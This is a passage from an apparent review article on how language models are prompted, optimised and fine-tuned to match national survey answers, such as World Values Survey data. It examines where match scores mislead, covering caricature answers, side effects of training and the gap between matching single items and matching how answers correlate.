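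The gains were largest where a country differs from the West in well-known ways. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, and three of the four models did best on Jordan. The improvement was only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's forecasts for these three countries were worse than its default answers, much like GPT-4o's answers for Finland. Models also did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. A country's good average score may therefore depend heavily on the model knowing that people there are religious.

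Models built for one region didn't forecast answers better than general models. Jais, an Arabic model, had a directional alignment of −0.022 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Because wording matters so much, researchers have begun to search for the best prompts automatically. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this with DSPy, a tool that tries instructions and worked examples and keeps those that raise a chosen score. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers from 15 countries, and tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two prompts, one from earlier research and one produced by DSPy. They gave DSPy half of the questions and their human answers for training and used the rest for evaluation.

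They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model prompted to speak for a country was, on average, as close to human answers as countries are to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with the existing prompt and 1.94 with the optimized one. Even with the optimized prompt, people from another country were typically a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it. On a plot of all the answers, the countries clustered together, while the models were scattered erratically and resembled no human population.

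This looks much worse than the results on the cultural map, probably partly because the measurements differ. A position on the map is a weighted sum of ten answers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Khan and colleagues measured distance question by question, so every error counts. Their measure may also be somewhat harsh. National averages tend to lie toward the middle of a scale, while a model has to pick one of the options, so some distance would remain even if the model always picked the closest one. The optimizer still removed most of the excess distance.

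Their other experiments give more reason to distrust small differences in score. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often changed answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, GPT-4o was asked to choose between saving lives in different countries. It favored some nationalities when it had to pick a side, but when the scale included a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

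Khan and colleagues also grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and then tried to recover the same groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the match was close to chance. This was true of both human and model answers, so it is a weakness of short questionnaires in general. They don't conclude that survey tests of models are fundamentally invalid, and they accept that models may be stable and steerable in narrower settings.

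*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DSPy to write a prompt optimized directly against the cultural map, with some countries held out. Optimization reduced the average distance, often by moving models away from their Western default, but the models still failed to match some countries. Holding out countries is a reasonable way to check whether a prompt works for countries that weren't used to write it, but it doesn't test whether the prompt would also work on questions outside the map.

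### What remains of the default

Naming a country in the prompt shifts a model's answers without fully replacing the values it usually expresses. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares ten models on 63 items in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The items come from the World Values Survey and the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Some prompts change only the language, some ask in English for the perspective of a person of a given nationality, such as Turkish, and some change the language and ask for that perspective.

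Naming the culture in the prompt helped more than changing the prompt's language. On Hofstede's measure of individualism, the average correlation between models and people across countries was 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.78 when an English prompt named the culture, and 0.59 when the prompt did both. Over the whole set of items, too, doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

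Even so, the models' overall pattern of answers stayed closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The effect is easiest to see on divisive moral questions. Dividing the standard deviation of countries' average answers by the mean gives a measure of how much the countries differ. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, this figure was 0.59 for people, 0.10 for the models when only the language changed, and 0.29 for the models when an English prompt named the culture. On abortion, the figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18. On these two questions, naming the culture produced at most half of the variation between countries found among people.

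Some of the variation these prompts produced was caricature. When asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama sometimes began its Russian answers with "Comrade". An answer based on a stereotype can still match a country's survey result, and the match score doesn't distinguish it from an answer that reflects the values of people there.

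### From survey answers to advice

Most chatbot users don't ask the model to fill in a questionnaire, but they might ask what to do about a son who has just come out as gay. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on both kinds of question. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, called a constitution, and Pourdavood wanted to know which cultures the resulting values resemble. He chose 55 World Values Survey items on which countries disagree strongly, then asked each one both directly and as a request for personal advice.

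On the direct questions, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. This makes them look more extreme than they are, because some people always disagree, so a national average almost never reaches the end of a scale. A model that chooses the end of the scale will therefore nearly always be outside the range.

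For the advice, Pourdavood added the sentence "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries. Another instance of Claude then read each reply and placed the values it implied on the original survey scale. A human coder who checked 40 replies agreed closely with its ratings. The country's name had almost no effect. The average standardized difference was 0.108, and even 0.2 counts as small. Three quarters of the comparisons showed no change at all, so the small average is not mainly the result of opposite changes canceling out. When the advice did change, it moved toward the country's survey answers 60 percent of the time. Only 3.5 percent of replies deferred to the user's own culture or values.

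Pourdavood's experiment can't show whether the survey score rises while the advice stays the same, because he never added the country to the direct survey questions. His sentence is close to "I am from Kenya", a version tested by Wedgwood and colleagues that had little effect on a later Claude model's survey answers. In both experiments, a passing mention of the user's country did little. Pourdavood calls his cue minimal, and he did not test whether Claude's advice would change if a user explicitly asked for an answer that fits Egyptian customs. He also can't separate the constitution's influence from that of the rest of Claude's training.

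Other models appear to respond more. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and care for aging parents. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The average rating was 4.23 for English prompts that named no country and 3.71 when the prompt included "I am from" and a country's name. For India, it was 3.05. The effect was clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash and modest for GPT-5.4, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the margin of error included zero, which fits Pourdavood's result. The comparison is rough because only 30 replies were to prompts without a country, and the raters knew each user's country, which may have influenced their ratings. Still, it suggests that cultural prompting can change advice as well as survey answers, at least in some models.

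### When a better forecast is what people need

Cultural prompting still has legitimate uses. A prompt that makes forecasts more accurate helps a pollster who only needs to know what Kenyans will say. Cultural prompting also helps a user who wants a wedding speech that will suit a Jordanian family. A good human speechwriter would find out what the family values and write accordingly, without adopting those values.

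The difficulty comes when people use a forecasting score to support a claim about something else:

| Use | What the model needs | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the result of a poll in Kenya | Knowledge of Kenyan opinion | Accuracy of its forecasts on new questions |
| Simulating a group of Kenyan respondents | Knowledge, plus answers that vary as people's do | Role-play answers, including their spread |
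| Giving advice that fits Kenyan customs, at a user's request | Knowledge, and the ability to apply it | The advice it gives after such a request |
| Helping Kenyan users who haven't mentioned their country | Suitable default values | Default answers and ordinary conduct |

The first use needs only a forecast, but the next two need more. Simulated respondents also have to disagree as real ones do, and Ziaei's results showed that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this. A model giving advice has to apply its knowledge of the country without assuming that the user matches the national average. A secular Jordanian who mentions their country may not want the advice that most Jordanians would give. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that their results describe whole populations and can't be used to infer what any individual believes.

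They also decline to call a closer match morally "correct". A developer might reasonably want a model to know that most people in a country think a husband should control his wife's career, but not to advise a wife on that basis. The gap between what the model can predict and how it behaves would then be deliberate.

Only the last use in the table requires the model itself to have values like those of the population, and a researcher's results from cultural prompting are not evidence that it does. A company may advertise that its chatbot reflects Kenyan values because, with such a prompt, it predicts Kenyan survey answers well. But a person in Nairobi who asks the chatbot about a quarrel with their father, without saying where they live, gets the model's default advice. The company could add a hidden sentence about Kenya to every conversation, but it would then have to test the model's advice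 with that sentence included. To change the default itself, it would have to change the model, for instance by training it on survey answers.

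## Training a model on survey answers

Training on survey answers changes a model's weights, so the effects can persist across prompts. The effect on the model's default answers depends on whether the training questions name a country. Some researchers train one model on many countries' answers and name the country in every question, which mainly improves the model's predictions of each country's answers. Others train a separate adapter for each culture on questions that name no country, which changes the model's default answers.

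Fine-tuning on any narrow set of examples can also damage unrelated abilities. Getting worse at algebra after learning Turkish survey answers is an ordinary side effect, because nobody uses a survey match score to judge algebra. A Goodhart effect requires the score to improve while the model's values improve less than the score indicates, or not at all.

### Turning survey answers into a training signal

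The simplest method gives the model one correct answer to each question, usually the most common one. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and one answer per culture to each. They had GPT-4 reword the questions, kept the answers the same, and tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for about six dollars per model. When asked whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic model learned to answer "strongly agree" and the English model "disagree".

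*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) used about 4,100 survey questions and answers to start simulated conversations between people from different cultures, then turned the conversations into 41,000 training examples. The examples contain reasons as well as answers, but GPT-3.5 made up the reasons, so they may not be the ones survey respondents would have given.

With a single correct answer y*, training minimizes

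loss = −log q(y*),

where q(y*) is the model's probability for that answer. In the hypothetical item from earlier, 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent of people choose the four options. The loss is zero if the model always picks the third option and 0.92 if it reproduces people's answers exactly. A model can therefore do perfectly on this loss only by ignoring the 60 percent of respondents who chose something else.

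A second method trains the model on the whole distribution of answers. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) minimize the forward KL divergence, KL(survey ‖ model), which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the survey's. Suh and colleagues chose the same loss for their Pew data because it trains the model to cover the full range of human answers.

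The first training stage in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) puts the model's distribution first instead. This version mostly penalizes answers that the model gives and people don't, and it penalizes a model less for dropping a minority opinion. Both versions are zero only when the two distributions match exactly, so the choice between them matters when the model can't reach an exact match. Both ignore the order of the answer options.

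The remaining methods come from training chatbots on human preferences. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with their own method. For direct preference optimization (DPO), they paired up the answer options and marked the more common one in each pair as better. The hypothetical item yields six such pairs. A population in which 97 percent chose the third option would yield the same six, as long as the other options kept their order. The model therefore learns the ranking of the answers from these pairs, but not the margins between them. Because the less common answer in a pair is never marked as better, training can keep pushing the model toward the top answer.

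For proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is the share of people who gave it. On the hypothetical item, a model that always picks the third option earns 0.40 on average. A model that answers in the same proportions as people earns

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.30.

This reward therefore favors a model that never disagrees with the majority. It resembles the reward in Ziaei's experiment, which made predictions more accurate and greatly narrowed their spread.

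The reward for group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this problem. The model answers each question several times, and the reward compares people's answers with the model's own:

reward = log(share of people giving the answer) − log(share of the model's replies giving it).

Suppose that eight of ten replies pick the third option, one the second and one the fourth. Without a small smoothing term, the rewards are −0.69 for the third option, 0.69 for the second and 1.10 for the fourth, so the model learns to give the answers it was giving too rarely more often. Averaged over the model's replies, this reward is roughly the negative KL divergence, with the model's distribution as the first argument, so it is highest when the two distributions match.

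### Which signals raise the score

Luo and colleagues trained models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. For 11 countries, they tested the models on a different questionnaire, the International Social Survey Programme. It had no suitable data for the three African countries, so there they used a held-out fifth of the World Values Survey data. Each prompt described a person by country and by up to four traits: gender, education, marital status, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The score is one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, times 100. With one trait in the prompt, the averages were:

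| Training signal | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| Most common answer only | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| Full distribution (Cao and colleagues' method) | 84.5 | not tested |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Reward for common answers (PPO) | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Reward for neglected answers (GRPO) | 83.9 | 77.9 |
| ACE-Align | 85.9 | 83.5 |

The Llama results are roughly what one would expect from the mathematics. The two training signals that target the whole distribution of answers helped, while training on the most common answer and rewarding common answers each made the model slightly worse. The Qwen results fit less well, because training on the most common answer improved the model's score and rewarding neglected answers didn't.

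ACE-Align trains the model in two passes, first on the most common answers and then on how answers change when one trait changes. If rural Mexicans answer a question half a step higher than otherwise similar urban Mexicans, the model's answer should also rise by half a step when "urban" becomes "rural" in the prompt. On Llama, the second pass alone raised the score to 82.7, well below the score with both passes. ACE-Align's lead over the full-distribution method and over GRPO was not statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

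Llama scored lower after training on the most common answer because predicting the majority answer is a different target from matching the distribution of answers. This is not a Goodhart effect on values, since the study measured only survey answers.

A higher score doesn't necessarily come from knowing more about a particular country. Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 150 questions with answers from 46 countries, using prompts that asked how someone from a named country would answer. They tested the models on new countries, new questions or both. In a control, they replaced the country's name in the test prompt with another country's, chosen at random, but still compared the answers with the original country's survey results.

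For Llama3-8B-Instruct, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.136 to 0.067 when the prompt named the right country. When it named the wrong country, the distance was 0.076, so about 87 percent of the improvement remained. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about 60 to 90 percent. The improvement remained partly because countries resemble each other on many questions. It probably also remained because the models, before this training, concentrated their token probabilities on one or two answers, and data from almost any country would teach them to spread the probability out. The tuned models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

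Someone who needs a forecast can use the whole improvement, but most of it is not evidence that a model has learned about Kenya in particular. This is also not a Goodhart effect, because the score was a bad measure of such knowledge even before training, when Llama3-8B-Instruct's distance was 0.136 with the right country and 0.139 with the wrong one.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, concentrated training on the groups that a model matched worst. They divided people in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times per group to rate, from 1 to 10, how important God is in the life of a person in that group, and measured the normalized Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers. For Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter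 Polish model, the five worst-matched groups were all Americans aged 18 to 64.

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter on these five groups' most common answers to 236 other questions. The training data left out the test question and every other question about religion, so the test question was held out in the usual sense. But they had also used it to choose the five groups, and it was their only test question. They repeated the procedure with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model whose five worst-matched groups were all Chinese. The table gives the average change in distance, so negative numbers are improvements.

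| Groups tested | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its target groups, from an average distance of 0.34 to 0.28. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter learned cultural patterns that carry over from one question to another. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the adapter made Bielik choose higher numbers for everybody. The average answer to the question about God is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. Higher numbers would therefore reduce the distance for many Americans and Slovaks and increase it for the Chinese, as happened. If Bielik had learned something about American culture, it should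 also have improved on the other 12 American groups, but it improved on six and got worse on six.

Qwen's results support the same conclusion. After training on the answers of largely secular Chinese groups, the model rated God as more important to those groups than it had before training, and its answers matched Americans' more closely. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that Qwen's earlier safety training interfered with the correction, and also mention the model's small size as a possible explanation. They tested neither. A control adapter, trained on the same questions with another country's answers, would help to distinguish cultural learning from a new tendency to pick high numbers.

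After the training, Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all Chinese. Four were people aged 65 and over, and the fifth was women aged 50 to 64. The new worst-matched group, Chinese men over 65 with little education, had a distance of 0.439, while the worst American group had a distance of 0.365 before training. The average distance over all 58 groups outside the training data rose by only 0.019, which wasn't statistically significant, so it barely reflected the change in the Chinese groups.

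The harm to the Chinese groups is an ordinary side effect of training only on Americans' answers, and it was visible in the survey score itself. The training produced a Goodhart effect only in the narrower sense that the five American groups stopped being a reasonable proxy for Bielik's worst errors. A developer who checked only those five would have reported a 17 percent improvement and missed that the distance for Bielik's worst-matched group had risen. These results don't show whether Bielik's conduct resembles anyone's values.

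Training on many countries at once seems to reduce the problem. ACE-Align improved Llama's average score in all 14 countries, and the poorer ones gained most. On the International Social Survey Programme, the average score gap between richer and poorer countries shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9.

### Offensive language and general knowledge

A few studies have tested tuned models on more than survey questions. Li and colleagues tested their tuned GPT-3.5 models mainly on content moderation, such as deciding whether a message in Arabic or Korean is offensive. They reported scores 8.1 percent higher than the original GPT-3.5's. They chose survey answers as training data because psychology research had found that people's attitudes and behavior tend to agree, and they expected the same of a model.

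Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, gave this method a harder test. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The training data were World Values Survey questions and answers, along with rewordings from the CultureLLM method. They tested the adapters on 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, mostly about offensive language and hate speech, with some on spam, threats and bias. They scored the adapters by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and seldom flags harmless ones.

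Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score fell from 30.0 without an adapter to 28.0 with each culture's adapter. More than half of the decline came from Spanish, which dropped from 39.1 to 25.9, while Chinese improved by two points and Arabic, Bengali and German hardly changed. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, two other instruction-tuned models, each lost about a point. The base version of Llama, which was not trained as a chatbot, improved from 23.8 to 27.2.

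Part of the base model's gain probably came from learning to follow instructions. Its share of unusable replies, such as those that repeated the question instead of answering, fell from 20.1 percent before training to 14.7 percent afterwards. A model can learn to choose one of the listed options from survey data on any topic. In the instruction-trained version of Llama, unusable replies fell even further, from 21.2 to 10.8 percent, but the score still declined, so its judgments must have become worse in some other way.

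Adilazuarda and colleagues also asked whether each adapter did best on its own culture. If M(i, j) is the score of the adapter for culture i on the tests for culture j, their measure of distinctiveness for n cultures is

D = (1/n) · Σ M(i, i) / max over j of M(j, i).

The score compares each culture's own adapter with the best adapter on that culture's tests, and 1 means that every adapter came first on its own culture's tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.76. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters came first on their own tests. The Spanish adapter also came first on seven other cultures' tests, and on the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter achieved 42 percent of the Spanish adapter's score. The Spanish adapter probably happened to make the model a better classifier in general, since Spanish-speaking respondents' values are unlikely to be the best guide to what Arabic speakers find offensive.

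Qwen2.5-7B did much better, with a distinctiveness of 0.92. But a high value can mean either that the adapters are well suited to their cultures or that they barely differ. If all ten scored the same on every test, each ratio would be 1, and so would the average.

The knowledge test was a set of exam questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 45.4 to an average of 42.8, and the base model's fell from 35.1 to an average of 33.6. The base model's score varied widely between adapters: it was 23.0 with the English adapter and 48.7 with the Bengali one. Survey answers from Bangladesh are unlikely to teach a model biology, so the variation probably reflects changes in how the model picks an option.

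Adding stories from NormAd to the survey data gave better results. NormAd is a collection of short stories about etiquette in different countries, such as whether a guest behaved acceptably at a friend's house. With both kinds of data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.9 on the moderation tests and 50.4 on knowledge, both well above its scores before this training. Its distinctiveness rose to 0.89. Gemma's knowledge score was ten points higher than with survey data alone, but its moderation score only returned to about its level before this training. Qwen changed little. Training on the stories alone was much less useful for general knowledge. Llama's score fell to 19.6 because 72 percent of its replies were unusable.

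The loss of general knowledge is an ordinary side effect that other narrow training might well have caused too. The lower moderation scores are harder to classify. Showing a Goodhart effect would require evidence that the models' survey match improved, but Adilazuarda and colleagues don't report the match after training. It would also require a test on which a country's values make a clear difference. Whether a Turkish message is spam has little to do with Turkish values, and even the tests of offensive language depend heavily on knowing the language and its slang.

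The study provides evidence against assuming that survey training will make a model more culturally competent on other tasks, but it also found an exception. When the team trained a single adapter on all the cultures' survey answers together, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's moderation score rose to 34.6, above both the separate adapters and the untrained model. This improvement came from survey data, though it can't have come from specializing in one culture.

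### Values that nobody meant to change

Training may also shift values other than the intended ones. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured this with ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including security, power, tradition and hedonism. Its dataset has 29,568 items, each with a social situation and an action that supports or violates one of these values. A model rates the action on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen compared the ratings before and after they tried to strengthen or weaken one value.

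The gain is the change in the target value, in the intended direction. The tax is calculated by correlating the shifts in every pair of values across situations, then combining these correlations into one number. A large tax means that many values shift together.

Chen and Shen first steered four models with examples in the prompt. The gain ranged from −0.18, when they tried to steer GPT-4o-mini away from stimulation, to 0.83, when they steered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite away from hedonism. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. They emphasize that similar gains can come with different taxes, but many of these differences are small relative to the standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

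The researchers tuned Qwen3-4B to care less about power, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with preference pairs, and saved six checkpoints along the way. With preference pairs, the gain was 0.120 and the tax 0.126 at step 120. By step 348, the gain had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158, so the extra training had only tied the values more closely together. Ordinary fine-tuning never produced a gain above 0.029 in the saved checkpoints, although the paper's text attributes the higher gains to it.

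These experiments used no survey answers and no target population, so they can't show a Goodhart effect on a survey match score. The shifts also aren't necessarily harmful, since Chen and Shen count any coordinated change as a tax, welcome or not. People's values are connected, so someone who came to care less about power would probably also change their mind about status or obedience. A model whose values had changed might do the same, whereas a model that had only learned new answers to a few questions might show no wider shift. To tell a harmful shift from a natural one, a researcher who tunes a model toward Kenyan survey answers would have to check whether its untargeted values move toward those of Kenyans or away from them.

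## What agreement on average can hide

People's answers to different survey questions are correlated. In an example from Libovický, people who want religion to have a bigger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers should stay at home with young children. The usual match scores don't measure these correlations, so a model can match a country on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people there don't.

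### Two questions and their overlap

Suppose that half of a population says yes to each of two questions, and that 90 percent of people answer both questions the same way:

| | Yes to question 2 | No to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to question 1 | 45% | 5% |
| No to question 1 | 5% | 45% |

With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the correlation is the share of people who say yes to both, minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

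correlation = (0.45 − 0.5 · 0.5) / (0.5 · 0.5) = 0.8.

A model that answers each question by a separate coin flip matches both items perfectly, but only half of its simulated respondents answer both questions alike, and the correlation between the answers is 0. A model whose respondents always give opposite answers also matches both items perfectly, with a correlation of −1. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that two populations can agree on every item without sharing any combination of answers.

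If shares a and b of the population say yes to two questions, the share who say yes to both can be anything from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of a and b. When both shares are 50 percent, that range is 0 to 50 percent. The range is narrow only when nearly everyone agrees. With shares of 95 and 90 percent, for example, it is 85 to 90 percent. The problem gets worse with more questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so 1,023 shares are free to vary, and the ten item results fix only ten of them.

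These connections are also how survey researchers decide that a set of questions measures anything at all. A standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha, compares the variance of people's total scores with the variances of the k separate items:

alpha = k / (k − 1) · (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores).

In the example, the answers to each question have a variance of 0.25. People's total scores have a variance of 0.9, which gives an alpha of 0.89, high enough for most researchers to treat the two questions as measures of one underlying attitude. The coin-flipping model's total scores have a variance of 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0. The axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map likewise exist only because people's answers to the ten questions correlate.

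### Comparing tables of correlations

To measure the joint match, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of items, once among people and once among simulated respondents, and put each set of results in a table called a correlation matrix. Libovický's 143 items form 10,153 pairs.

One way to compare the matrices is to measure the gaps between their entries, for instance with the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. Another is to correlate the entries, which checks whether the same pairs of questions are strongly related in both matrices. This correlation ignores the overall strength of the relationships. If three pairs correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model, the entries correlate perfectly, but the root mean square error is 0.43.

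Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance, a measure based on the gaps. It is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Each simulated respondent answers all the questions in a single conversation, so later answers can depend on earlier ones.

### The best match had a poor structure

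The table compares some of Libovický's results with American answers to the World Values Survey. The last column gives the norm of each correlation matrix, which is larger when answers are more strongly connected. The human row gives the range for six countries, and its first two columns compare those countries with each other.

| Respondents | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance | Strength of correlations |
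|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasons before answering | 0.022 | 1.62 | 2.80 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| LLaMA 3, reasons before answering | 0.059 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Human populations | 0.009–0.069 | 0.64–0.95 | 1.06–1.66 |

Mistral came closest to the American averages when it gave reasons first, about as close as Western countries are to each other. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, far outside the human range. The strength of the American correlations is 1.66, so a model whose answers were completely unrelated would have been at most 1.66 away. Mistral's answers were strongly connected, just not in the way Americans' answers are. (The published norms are too small to be raw sums over 143 items, so they have presumably been rescaled, but they can still be compared with each other.)

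These figures come from sampled answers. When Mistral reasoned before answering but always took the most likely next token, its mean squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the largest gap between any two of the countries. This method also produces only one set of answers, so no correlation can be computed.

Across all the models, languages and countries, a better item match tended to go with a worse self-correlation distance (the correlation between the two measures was −0.39). But this didn't hold for every model. The correlation was −0.66 for Mistral and −0.37 for LLaMA 3, but slightly positive for Qwen and EuroLLM. All four are small, older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

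### Ten groups and 193 questions

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making a model answer like members of a group. They asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 World Values Survey questions, 500 times each, with role-play prompts for ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. They also tested OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate adapter for each group. Its developers had trained the adapters on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

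OpinionGPT matched people's answers to individual questions better than role play did for eight of the ten groups. To compare correlations, the team calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options, then checked which questions' averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. They also compared two random halves of the human data, and a version in which they had shuffled the averages among groups to remove any correlations.

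| Compared with the full human data | Match of pattern (1 is perfect) | Root mean square error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Role-play prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human sample, compared with each other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Role play matched the pattern slightly better, and OpinionGPT made slightly smaller errors, but neither came close to the human data. When Williams and colleagues averaged the questions within 12 broad topics, role play's pattern score rose to 0.240, while OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018, no better than shuffling.

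These correlations describe groups rather than individuals. Two opinions can be correlated across countries without being correlated among the people of any one country. Ten groups are also few data points for estimating more than 15,000 correlations. The two human halves agree almost perfectly, which rules out sampling error among survey respondents as the explanation, but a different choice of groups might produce quite different correlations.

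### Tuning on one question at a time

Libovický tuned no models, and OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit rather than on the survey. Their results therefore show that a model can match a survey's marginal distributions without matching its joint distribution, but not that optimizing the survey score causes this.

Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained models on survey answers. They used a 21-item values questionnaire from the European Social Survey and a questionnaire on teachers' confidence in their own abilities from the OECD's TALIS survey. The models received a description of a respondent and predicted that person's answers. One version learned from single questions, as in most of the studies in the previous section. Another learned from whole questionnaires and saw the respondent's earlier answers before predicting the next one.

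The table shows the errors of Qwen3.5-9B. Item error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's and people's answers to each question. Combination error is the same measure for complete sets of answers to related questions, and reliability error is the average gap between the model's and people's alpha.

| Test | Error | Untuned | Single questions | Whole questionnaires | Combined method |
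|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values, new questions | Item | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| | Combination | 0.124 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| | Reliability | 0.507 | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Teachers, new countries | Item | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| | Combination | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| | Reliability | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.076 | 0.003 |

On the teachers' questionnaire, training on single questions removed 83 percent of the item error but only 2 percent of the reliability error. With a second model, Ministral-3-8B, item error fell by 85 percent or more in all three tests on this questionnaire, but reliability got slightly worse. Someone who tracked only item error would have seen a large improvement and missed that the simulated teachers' answers still had little internal consistency.

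The untuned models had the same problem, so this is not quite a Goodhart effect. When a model answers each question without seeing the others, only the respondent's description can connect its answers, and training could not have restored the missing connections. The combination error still fell considerably, partly because wrong item percentages also produce wrong combinations, and training made those percentages more accurate.

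Generating whole questionnaires fixed most of the reliability error but usually made the match on single items worse. The combined method avoids this by generating complete questionnaires with one model, then weighting them so that the overall percentages agree with those predicted by the single-question model. The weights change how much each questionnaire counts, but not the answers within it. This method had the lowest reliability and combination errors in all 12 tests and usually matched single items as well as any other method. It is therefore possible to match both single items and combinations of answers well, at least when predicting answers to short questionnaires.

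However, showing a model earlier answers isn't always enough. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on linked answers from Pew's panel. Jev predicted that 16 percent of men with traditional values would consider men and women similar in workplace abilities, but 56 percent did. Giving Jev an earlier answer often improved its predictions but left the associations between answers too strong or too weak. Wu and Xiao reversed the order of two questions in two cases, and the simulated population changed both times, so Jev's predictions couldn't all describe the same people.

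### Typical people and missing variety

The answers are overly tidy, probably because models describe the typical member of a group. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 profiles from real respondents to the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions for each. The details in the profiles explained 19 percent of the variance in people's own answers. The same details produced variance in the models' answers equal to 62 percent of the human total for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini.

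The models therefore exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and understated the differences among people of the same kind. These errors can offset each other in the total variance. Suchecki and Florès's figures imply that the total variance of Gemini's answers was nearly 90 percent of the human total, so a check of the overall spread would have looked reassuring. But people's answers varied in 9.7 independent directions and each model's in about 5, on a measure that would equal 15 if no two questions were related. Repeating the prompt added only 12 percent of the variance that the profiles leave unexplained in people.

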